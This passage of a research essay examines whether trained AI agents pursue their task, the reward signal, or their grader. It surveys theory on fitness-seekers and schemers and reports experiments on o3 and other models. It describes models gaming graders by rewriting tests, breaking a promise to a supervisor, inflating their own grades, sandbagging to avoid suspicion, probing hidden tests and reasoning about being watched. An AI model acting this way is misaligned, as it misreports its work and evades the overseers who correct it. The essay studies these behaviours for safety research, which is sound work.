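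An agent that already has other values may have a reason to avoid reward. A robot that cares about the plants can foresee that pressing a reward button would train it to press the button more, and that the plants would then go dry, so it has a reason to leave the button alone. This reasoning protects the robot's values only if it came to care about the plants before it understood the button, which is the order Turner expects.

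Turner concedes that capable agents will probably have weaker, secondary values about reward, as some people seem to. Turner also concedes that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, though pleasure may not be the same as the brain's reward signal.

The claim is also narrower than the essay's title suggests. In September 2023 Turner added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a model of the world. Developers have often used PPO on language models. The original essay left open what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model was trained on text about rewards and graders, so it may start with thoughts about them that further training could strengthen. Turner acknowledged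 this in 2025 and called it an empirical question.

### What a planning agent comes to want

Agents that plan with a learned model of the world fall outside Turner's restriction. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steve Byrnes divides such an agent into a planner with desires and a procedure that edits those desires. The procedure compares how desirable a situation seemed with the reward the agent received, and adjusts the desires to reduce any discrepancy. It has no understanding of the world, so it uses rules of thumb, such as crediting whatever the planner was thinking about at the time. Byrnes concludes that the whole system works to maximize reward, but the planner generally aims at something else.

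One reason is timing. If the procedure mainly credits what came slightly before an unexpected reward, the reward comes too late to get much of the credit. Byrnes calls another reason "finders keepers". Suppose the thought of wet soil starts with a desirability of 0, and each day's score of 1 closes half the remaining gap to 1. Its desirability rises to 0.5, then 0.75, and reaches 0.999 after ten days. The robot then learns that a program turns the sensor's reading into a score. From then on, it can think about the score whenever it succeeds, but wet soil already predicts the reward almost perfectly, so hardly any discrepancy is left to credit to the score. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking.

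This protection lasts only while the score matches the state of the soil. If the sensor jams at "wet" while the robot can see that the soil is dry, the robot expects a score of 0 and receives 1. The training procedure then attributes this large discrepancy to whatever the robot is thinking about, which may be the score.

Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, a desire for reward to the exclusion of everything else. The weak drive is more likely because credit spreads over many thoughts. Suppose a robot values wet soil at 0.8 and a score of 1 at 0.2. Watering yields both nine times in ten, so it is worth 0.9 to the robot, while the cloth yields only the score and is worth 0.2. The robot therefore waters the plants, even though it also wants reward.

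### Where the two sides part

Turner can accept that an advanced agent would discover where its reward comes from, and even seize the reward button. Turner quotes Quintin Pope, who expects an agent to want control of the button so that nobody can use it to change the agent's values. Seizing the button would therefore be poor evidence of reward-seeking. Locking the button away afterward would fit Pope's explanation, while holding it down forever would fit Cohen's.

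Cohen disagrees with Turner and Byrnes about what the agent uses to choose between plans. In Cohen's argument, it uses predicted reward, so it changes what it tries to bring about when it discovers that the reward comes from the camera. Turner and Byrnes think it uses values left behind by past rewards, so it will act on that discovery only if doing so serves those values.

Cohen's best support for the premise comes from tasks that an agent has to figure out as it goes. For example, an agent might play a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. Habits from earlier games won't be enough to do well, so it has to guess what earns reward in each new game, test its guesses in the first few rounds, and use what it learned in the rest. Cohen accepts that a policy could handle some narrow tasks without reasoning like this, but not that it could handle the full range of useful work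 in the world.

The games show that a capable agent must be able to pursue reward when reward is its best evidence of what to do, but not that it would choose reward over the task when it knows what the task is. Still, an agent that has learned to find out what earns reward has a strategy that works on every task in its training. Turner's essay allows that if training covers many kinds of task, all of them may strengthen thoughts about reward, whereas each task-specific skill is strengthened only by its own task.

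### Selection along a causal chain

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from an AI safety research organization, develops this idea into a way of predicting motives. It starts from a causal graph, which in simplified form runs:

acts → results of the task → reward → reinforcement of those acts → influence in deployment → later consequences

A motive has influence in deployment, the period when developers put the system to use, if it still shapes what the system does. We can judge a motive by whether the acts it leads to would cause training to preserve it. Three families of motives do as well as possible by this standard.

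| Family | What a motive in this family pursues | A household robot with such a motive |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Influence in deployment, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward | Wants a high score, or wants to be the version its owner keeps |
| Schemers | Some later consequence of having influence | Wants control of the household, and scores well so that its owner will keep it |
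| Kludges | Many things further back in the chain | Has a separate habit for each chore, which together earn the highest scores |

Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges could all behave the same way in training, so we need something other than that behaviour to tell which is more likely. Redwood Research suggests that fitness-seekers and schemers may have an advantage over kludges because a single goal works in every context, and training may reinforce a widely useful pattern more often. Schemers must also reason that they should seek reward only while it serves their further goal. Training never includes a case where seeking reward doesn't serve that goal, so this reasoning might fade, turning the schemer into a fitness-seeker.

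Reward has no special place among the things a fitness-seeker might want. One alternative is the return on a single act, which is the quantity that many training methods use to reinforce it:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If the only reward comes at the end of a training episode and there is no discounting, every act in the episode has the same return, so an agent that seeks return behaves like one that seeks reward. The two agents can differ if developers also give a bonus for each act, because an agent that cares only about its present act may sacrifice the others to get that act's bonus.

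Influence-seekers are another kind of fitness-seeker, and they want influence in deployment for its own sake. Developers could distinguish them from reward-seekers with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer the system full control of its own training inside a sealed environment. A pure reward-seeker that believed the offer would set its reward to the maximum, even if it expected its developers to discard it afterwards. An influence-seeker would decline to avoid being discarded. Influence-seekers do not value the task, the belief that they succeeded, or the reward signal, although they would usually complete the task, believe they had succeeded, and receive the reward. Redwood Research warns that if developers keep removing the reward-seekers they notice, they may select influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to notice.

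How strongly training favours these motives over the intended one depends on how often the reward is wrong. Suppose watering scores 1 on nine days in ten and 0 otherwise, while using a cloth always scores 1 but the cloth is within reach on only one day in twenty. A robot that values the task averages 0.9. A robot that uses the cloth whenever it can averages 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.905, or 0.95 if the cloth is within reach on half the days. Without the cloth, the two robots score equally well, so this kind of selection can't favour either. Redwood Research mentions inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a system during training that it may exploit flaws in its reward. A system that means to follow instructions can then score nearly as well as one that wants reward.

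The model has limits as a forecast. Training can't select a motive that never appears. If early penalties stop a robot from ever trying the cloth, it won't learn what reward the cloth would bring, so the result depends on the order in which the robot learned things, which a single causal chain leaves out. Ties between motives are also common, and the model breaks them with "implicit priors", such as a preference for simple goals or the habits a language model acquired in pretraining. These priors play the same role as the owner's 3 to 1 odds, and nobody has measured them well. Turner's point about evolution applies less to this model, because it includes kludges and doesn't assume that selection for reward produces a desire for it.

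### When the score is wrong

Suppose an agent sincerely wants whatever its reward was supposed to measure. It still has to find out what that is from a score that may be wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask how well any agent could do in this position. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

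$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)),$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ may differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. There $C_s$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

They measure failure by regret, the true reward an agent misses compared with the best it could have earned if it had known the truth. Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half the greatest regret possible. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image:

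1. Take any world with true reward $\dot R$ and corruption $C$. In its mirror image, the true reward is $1 - \dot R$, and the corruption function turns the value around before applying $C$.
2. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.
3. If it earns a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the first world, it earns $t - G$ in the mirror image.
4. Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least it could have earned in the first world. Its regret there is $M - G$. In the mirror image the most it could have earned is $t - m$, so its regret is $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$.
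5. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is half of that or more.

If $M$ is 10 and $m$ is 0, an agent that earns 7 in the first world has a regret of 3 there and 7 in the mirror image. The robot can avoid the shower and bake cakes, but it can't tell from its observations whether the corrupt reward comes from the shower or the cakes.

This version of the problem is extreme because it allows a score that is unrelated to the truth. Everitt and colleagues therefore limit the corruption to at most $q$ states and assume that high true rewards are common and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They compare an agent that maximizes observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence of true reward. In the worst case, both do almost as badly as possible. With 25 states, the average regret per step can be 0.96 out of a possible 1. The second agent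 isn't trying to fool itself, but it still has to decide which observed reward best indicates high true reward, and that observed reward may come from a corrupt state. De Font-Reaulx's agents, which also treat reward as evidence, would have the same difficulty unless they could recognize a false signal.

Extra information helps if it lets the agent check one state from another. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by visiting it, so it never gets evidence against the reading in the shower. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" when the agent can also learn about states it is not in. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which corrupts what the agent sees, and the readings are 0 for the first state and 1 for the second.

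| Kind of feedback | What the agent sees | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 for the first state while there, 1 for the second while there | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | 0 for the first and 1 for the second, from both states | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any other answer would mean that both states had given false readings. More generally, an agent that wants true reward can learn it if it can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ states. At most $q$ of those states can give false readings, so the majority is right. In the table, two states were enough because they happened to agree. If they had disagreed, the agent would have needed a third.

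For the robot in the shower, this could mean going to the kitchen and asking someone whether it should be in the shower. Everitt and colleagues think that careful human evaluations and stories about good and bad conduct could meet the condition. Watching what people do is less reliable, because it mostly reveals the value of situations close to the present one. The guarantee suits faulty sensors better than faulty judges, because asking from several rooms won't help if the person in the kitchen is wrong about showers. The guarantee also applies only to an agent that already wants true reward. An agent that wants the observed reward could learn in the kitchen that the shower's reading is false and go back to the shower anyway.

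Where checking isn't possible, some randomness can limit the harm from corrupt rewards. A "quantilizing" agent picks at random among states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and high true rewards are common, its average regret is at most about 0.06. Everitt and colleagues ran several agents 100 times each on a small grid where some tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0.

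| Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax, which favours acts with higher estimates but leaves more to chance | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer with a threshold of 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The Q-learning agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Its choices fit Turner's description of a reward optimizer, though it had no concept of reward beyond a table of estimates. Turner excludes agents that learn from such tables, so this result doesn't contradict him. On a small grid the agent can try everything, so it finds the corrupt tile and learns to stay there, but a robot in a house may never try the cloth.

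### Tendencies without a single target

A trained agent may have several aims, with different ones in control at different times, though participants in the dispute have so far mostly assumed that it has one main aim. A commenter on the forum version of Turner's essay agreed at least that policies learned by reinforcement are "probably not purely described as optimizing anything".

Redwood Research likewise presents its pure types as idealizations and expects real motives to be mixed. How a mixture behaves may depend on whether the agent thinks it is in training. Suppose a robot gives wet soil a weight of 1 and the score a weight of $2p$, where $p$ is its credence that it is being trained. Given a choice between wet soil with a score of 0 and dry soil with a score of 1, it takes the score when $p$ is above 0.5 and waters the plants when $p$ is below 0.5. Its owner might conclude that it wants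 the score after testing it only in a laboratory, or that it wants the plants watered after watching it only at home. Other fitness-seekers might choose the score in both places because they act as if they are in training, however strong the evidence against it.

That robot still has a consistent rule for weighing one thing against another. Byrnes doubts that learned desires will be so orderly. The procedure that edits them makes local changes to a complicated model of the world, and nothing guarantees that the results are consistent. A plan can seem attractive when the agent thinks about it one way and unattractive when it thinks about it another way, just as someone can want both to get up early and to stay in bed. A robot like this might see "wipe the sensor with a wet cloth" as good housekeeping but not "make the sensor give a false reading", even if the two describe the same act.

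An agent with a single target can still behave differently in different situations. A robot that wants only the score will water the plants when it thinks the sensor is secure and use the cloth when it thinks the sensor isn't, because its beliefs about how to score have changed. To test whether its aims also vary, an observer would have to keep those beliefs the same and change something else, such as the room or the wording of the request. If the robot knows in both rooms that the cloth would work, is equally sure in both that it is being trained, and uses the cloth in only one, a desire for the score alone can't explain the difference.

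Broad training may work against such a patchwork of habits. A robot with a separate habit for each chore has nothing to guide it on a new one, but a robot that works out what would score well, or what its owner wants, can start at once. Each new chore in training therefore favors the more general motive. A system trained on only a few kinds of task could keep its patchwork indefinitely.

An agent's mixture of goals may also change after training. Redwood Research thinks a system given time to reflect on its values might settle on whichever long-term goals it has, even if they began as a small part of the mixture. An agent that cares about the distant future has a reason to preserve that desire, while one that wants reward in the current episode has little reason to make sure it still wants reward in later episodes.

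## What experiments on language models have found

Researchers can test whether a language model pursues the task or the reward signal by putting it in a situation where doing the task and satisfying the grader require different actions. When developers train a model to write code, the grader is often a program that runs the code against a set of tests.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, change what a model believes about its grader to test whether it pursues the task or the reward signal. Like Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention, their method changes one thing and checks whether the model's behaviour changes in response.

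### Planting a belief about the grader

The experimenters train the model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers, written as if some claim were true. In one set, the claim is that OpenAI's code grader gives higher marks to programs that use double quotation marks. The documents never describe an AI model responding to this scoring, because the model being trained might then just copy what it had read.

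Putting the claim in the prompt would be much easier, but a capable model may not believe a strange claim it reads there, or may take it for a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues tried the prompt approach with GPT-5.5, a more recent OpenAI model. In two comparisons, the model leaned towards the grader's taste by 19 and 40 percentage points. When they added one line hinting at a hidden task, it leaned away from the grader's taste by 9 and 5 points.

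A single planted belief is not enough either, because the resulting behavior can have two explanations. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotes and starts using them, it may want the grader's approval, or it may have inferred that users like double quotes too. Højmark and colleagues call this "belief transfer" and saw it early on. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European law that required list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it wrote list comprehensions.

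They therefore give the grader and another party opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers some feature while the other party prefers the alternative. A second copy learns the reverse. If the feature appears in a share $p_1$ of the first copy's programs and a share $p_2$ of the second copy's, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

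A positive gap means the model gives more weight to the grader than to the other party. The gap is zero if the model ignores both parties or gives them equal weight. The logarithm of the odds is useful because a feature that already appears in 90 percent of programs has little room to rise. On this scale, increases from 50 to 73 percent and from 90 to 96 percent both count as about one unit.

The other party was the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership or European law, which the experimenters expected to matter least. The features were three choices of Python style that don't affect whether a program is correct.

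### Models with a known target

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues made three models whose targets they already knew. They put OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in situations where the grader, the users and the leadership wanted different things. For each party, they kept the runs in which the model had followed that party, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing the party appeared to be its own wish, and trained a copy of the model on the edited runs.

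On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. For example, the model trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than when the preferences were reversed. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users, which was the least thoroughly trained of the three models, slightly favoured the grader's preferences. When the experimenters asked each model directly whom it served, the model trained to please users named users 82 percent of the time, and the model trained to please the grader named the grader 99 percent of the time.

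The check also showed that reading the invented documents made the models less likely to act on their target's wishes. In a separate test, the share of their actions that matched those wishes fell from about 70 percent to about 40 percent, though they still favoured their target roughly three times as often as either other party. The procedure therefore weakens the disposition it is meant to measure, which could make a real preference look smaller than it is.

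### OpenAI's o3 during training

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The checkpoints were saved during reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies, covering every combination of party pair, feature and direction, and tested them on 14 kinds of coding task.

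Averaged over the tasks, the model's preference for the grader over each of the other parties grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints. Its preferences among the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on some other tasks. On coding problems built around a moral dilemma, the model's preference for the grader over users more likely shrank than grew.

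These results concern the reward signal, or more exactly the grader's judgment. Both quotation styles produce working code, so an agent that cared only about working code, or only about believing that its code works, would have no reason to follow the grader's taste.

### A promise to a supervisor

The same experimenters next tested something more important than punctuation. The model needs administrator rights to finish a coding assignment. To get them, it has to promise a supervisor never to use an editing tool that the assignment requires. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

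| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column applies the formula above to the two rates. The gap was also small early in training and large later in a second task, which pressures the model to falsify a regulatory report.

The large gap in the late checkpoint's behavior between the two beliefs suggests that it acted on what it thought the grader wanted. An agent that wanted to finish the code, or only to believe that the code was finished, would have broken the promise under either belief, and one that wanted to keep its word, or only to believe that it had, would have kept it. The documents might also have changed the model's idea of what the task was, but its reasoning sometimes suggests otherwise. In one transcript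 that Højmark and colleagues picked as an illustration, the model recalls that the leadership counts a broken commitment as a failure, works out that the tests will determine its mark, and breaks the promise.

The 87 percent is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke the promise before it had read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour. Almost all the change came from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty. Perhaps the model had already assumed that graders reward finished work, which is usually true of coding tests.

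### Training on tests that a model can cheat

The experimenters also had two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding problems with flawed grading. Both had learned to rewrite the test files instead of solving the problems, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The models might have learned only this narrow trick or acquired a general interest in what graders reward.

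The documents about Python style never mentioned the trick, but the average shift towards the grader's preference for comprehensions or loops still rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose from 2 to 15. The models' editing of test files would not by itself have led anyone to expect this change in style. This is some of the better evidence that training on a score that rewards cheating can make a model more responsive to its grader in general, at least on short coding problems.

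### Other ways to explain the gap

The late o3 checkpoint mentions the documents more often in its reasoning than the early checkpoint does, even when its reasoning isn't longer, so it might follow the grader more because it thinks about the documents more. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only runs in which the model correctly recalled a party's preference. The gap between the grader and each other party still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 in every case. But on ten of the tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's runs, which leaves few runs to compare.

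The filter also doesn't rule out that in many runs the model never weighed the two parties against each other, because only the grader came to mind. On the four sets of tasks where the experimenters counted mentions, the models' reasoning almost never mentioned what users or the leadership wanted or what European law required, and it mentioned the grader far more often. A model that remembers only what the grader prefers could also still infer that users prefer the same thing, which is the belief transfer that the second party was supposed to prevent.

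The version of the experiment that used prompts also conflicts with the main result. Both the early and late checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the late one did not do so consistently more. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the late checkpoint's habit of reasoning about tests, and to its being worse at following instructions in prompts generally. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers also expected reward-seeking to increase, and they count finding that increase with the documents as evidence in favour of the document method. The models with known targets are a better reason to trust the method, since the experimenters knew in advance what it should find in them.

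The paper lists several other limits. The evidence about growth comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short problems. Something the experiments didn't include, such as OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour, might influence the models more than the grader does. If the method finds no gap in a new model, the model may not care about its grader, or the documents may have failed to plant the belief. More capable models may also notice that the belief was planted.

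The method also doesn't distinguish a model that wants high scores for their own sake from one that wants them to avoid being retrained. Both would use the style of quotation marks that the grader prefers. An experimenter could tell them apart by also making the model believe that this grader's scores will never affect its training or use. Only the first model would then still have a reason to pursue high scores.

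### What models write about being graded

The reasoning that models write before they answer provides more direct evidence. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examine this reasoning over the same stretch of o3's training. They use "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario in the task. For instance, when told not to use code for a calculation, the model considers whether anyone could see it running code in its private reasoning.

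Metagaming increased over training in tests of both the model's abilities and its conduct. Remarks that the situation looks like a test of alignment, a narrower kind of metagaming, rose from 2 to 20.6 percent of runs in the conduct tests but stayed at zero in the ability tests. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase, because in the task about falsifying reports, the share of runs with metagaming rose while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

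Safety training had mixed effects. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compare the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released:

| Task | Runs with metagaming | Runs with the bad act |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |
| Answering questions when a high score would block the model's release | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Recording readings that exceed a limit | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

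The released model in the last row may have come to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about being graded. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which. Reasoning about being graded was rare in ordinary use. They confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding agent inside the company and about 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT replies.

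These rates measure how often a model reasons about its grader. A model that does this isn't necessarily a reward-seeker, because it might then disregard what the grader rewards. In one task, o3 reasoned about oversight more as training went on, but its rate of misconduct was about the same at the end as at the start.

### How to read the transcripts

Critics have objected to the concept of metagaming. A model sees only the text of a prompt, which seldom makes clear what counts as part of the task. One author may want the model to think only about writing a program, while another may expect it to consider how someone will judge the program, as a student does in an exam. To work out what the author wants, the model has to reason about the author, which may itself count as metagaming.

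In one published transcript, the model has to decide, as part of a test of self-knowledge, whether a passage belongs to a process by which developers oversee its behaviour. It reasons at length about where the passage came from, which is hard to avoid when answering such a question. Schoen and Nitishinskaya present this transcript as a case where the reason for the model's answer can't be read directly from its reasoning. They also found that o3 began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was judging it, and that the meanings of these words shifted during training.

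The objection is strongest when a prompt is ambiguous or is about the model's own situation. It is weaker when the instruction is clear and the model reasons about whether anyone would catch it disobeying, because that question is about consequences and answering it would not clarify what the author wanted.

A second criticism is that much of the behaviour people blame on reward-seeking is closer to a reflex. Some models keep using a flattering phrase after a user has explained that it annoys them and the model has agreed. A model pursuing the user's approval would change tactics. A fixed reflex would not change with planted beliefs, but the late o3 checkpoint's behaviour did, so a reflex can't explain that result, though it may explain many everyday habits that irritate users.

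Users also disagree about how often these models cheat. Some find that a model that cheats in tests hardly ever does so in their daily work, while others often catch it cheating when they leave it to work alone for hours. Both could be right if reward-seeking depends on the setting. A model may pursue a score when a task resembles its training tasks, with a clear goal and an automatic check, and act differently in a conversation about how to design a program.

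### Awareness that models do not write down

Developers can also check a model's internal activity for signs that it is aware of a grader. Højmark and colleagues summarize two findings from Anthropic's reports on its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in around 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell.

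The Fable 5 result is more informative here because it shows that the representation affected what the model did. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's report, says that hidden awareness of being graded appeared in about 24 percent of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating the grader, and about 3 percent of the time in real use. According to the summary, this awareness mostly affected how the model presented its work, not the code itself. The difference between the two rates fits the idea that reward-seeking depends on the setting.

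Developers and testers have also described cheating that bears on what the model itself believed. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got hold of the correct answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It seems to have wanted a score that would pass an inspection rather than the highest possible score. It knew that it had cheated, so it can't have been aiming to believe that it had done the task honestly. In another case, METR, an organization that tests AI models, found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using its intermediate submissions to uncover a task's hidden tests. This model was also trying to raise its score, and it was in a position to know what it was doing.

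### When a model's grade is its reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave models direct control of the signal. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, classify film reviews and summarize news articles. Training lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, one of the methods that Turner's argument covers. There were three conditions:

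| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside measure of quality |
| Honest | Yes | The same outside measure |
| Self-graded | Yes | The model's own grade |

A short proof predicts the outcome for an ideal reward maximizer. Let $a_w$ be the act of giving oneself the top grade, which always earns 1, and suppose that honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average. If $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect from act $a$ in situation $s$ followed by the best possible acts, with later rewards discounted, then for any honest act $a$

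$$Q^*(s,a_w) - Q^*(s,a) \ge 1 - r_{\text{task}}.$$

An agent whose honest work earns 0.2 therefore loses at least 0.8 each time it grades itself honestly.

When Llama summarized articles in the self-graded condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both around 0.20. Grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 for summaries but by about 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75 percent of the sums right, so a model can learn to inflate its score and still do the task.

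This experiment is more informative about what the reward signal reinforces in training than about what the models wanted. REINFORCE made high grades more likely because high grades were the reward. The models needed no concept of reward for this to happen, just as Turner's robot came to water more often without any concept of a score. The low accuracy is unsurprising, because the reward in this condition contained no information about whether the answer was good.

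### Does the model believe its grades?

The experiment recorded only the grades that the model wrote. The model might have become convinced that its summaries were excellent, or it might have learned to write a high number after them without believing they deserved it.

The honest condition seems closer to a measure of belief, because the grades there had no effect on the reward. The models still graded their summaries about 0.55 higher than the outside measure did, which Africa and Ting describe as baseline overconfidence. The link between grade and reward can therefore explain only about 0.37 of the 0.92. But even the 0.55 may not be overconfidence, because the outside measure for summaries was ROUGE, which counts the overlap in wording with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low ROUGE score, so a model that gave it a high grade could be right. In arithmetic and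 film reviews, where each question has a correct answer, the models in the honest condition graded their work little or no higher than the outside measure did.

Further tests could distinguish what the trained model believes from what it reports. An experimenter could show the model its own answers as if another model had written them and ask which are correct. Another test could let the model either submit its answer or pass the question to a better model, with a reward that depends on the true result. If the model gives itself a 1 but passes the question on, it doesn't believe the grade. A third test would look for a signal in the model's activations that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If that signal is still present when the model grades every answer 1, the model still has information that its grades leave out.

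If these tests showed that the model believed its grades, they would show that training had given it a false belief, but not that the model had been trying to get one. Brunnermeier and Parker's investors are likewise too optimistic without having chosen to be.

### An experiment on the model's own belief

To test whether a model values only believing that its task succeeded, an experiment has to change what the model will later believe about its success while keeping its score the same. None of these experiments did that. One sign to look for in such a test is the model hiding evidence of failure from itself.

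Coding agents offer a natural way to test this, because during long tasks they often have to replace the record of their earlier work with a short summary, and from then on they know only what the summary contains. Suppose an agent sees its code fail a test just before writing the summary. If the summary mentions the failure, a separate program will attempt a repair, which succeeds 70 percent of the time, and the agent will learn the result. If the summary omits the failure, the code will stay broken, but the agent will later be 90 percent confident that it works.

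A task-valuing agent reports the failure, because that gives a 70 percent chance of a working program. A belief-targeting agent that values belief in success in proportion to its confidence leaves the failure out, because its expected confidence is then 0.9 instead of 0.7. A signal-valuing agent's choice depends on the grader, so the experimenter must also vary the agent's beliefs about the grader.

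| What the agent believes | Task-valuing | Signal-valuing | Belief-targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will see only the summary, and its score is already final | Reports the failure | No preference | Leaves it out |
| It will see only the summary, and the grader rewards candid summaries | Reports the failure | Reports the failure | Leaves it out |
| The tests will run again at once and trigger any repair, and the grader rewards summaries without failures | No preference | Leaves it out | No preference |

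The experimenter could plant these beliefs with documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, and use the same formula. Two copies of the model would hold the same belief about the grader, but one would expect to see only the summary and the other would expect the tests to run again. The experimenter would then measure how much more often the first copy leaves out the failure. The difference would be zero if the model omits failures from habit or to impress whoever reads the summary. The separate repair program is also important, because without it a model might hide the failure to avoid more work.

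A positive difference would be evidence that the model values its later self's confidence, though perhaps only as a means to something else. A difference of zero would be harder to interpret, because the model might not value its later confidence or the documents might not have convinced it. The model might also value its own beliefs but not regard whatever reads the summary as itself, and so have no reason to protect that reader from bad news.
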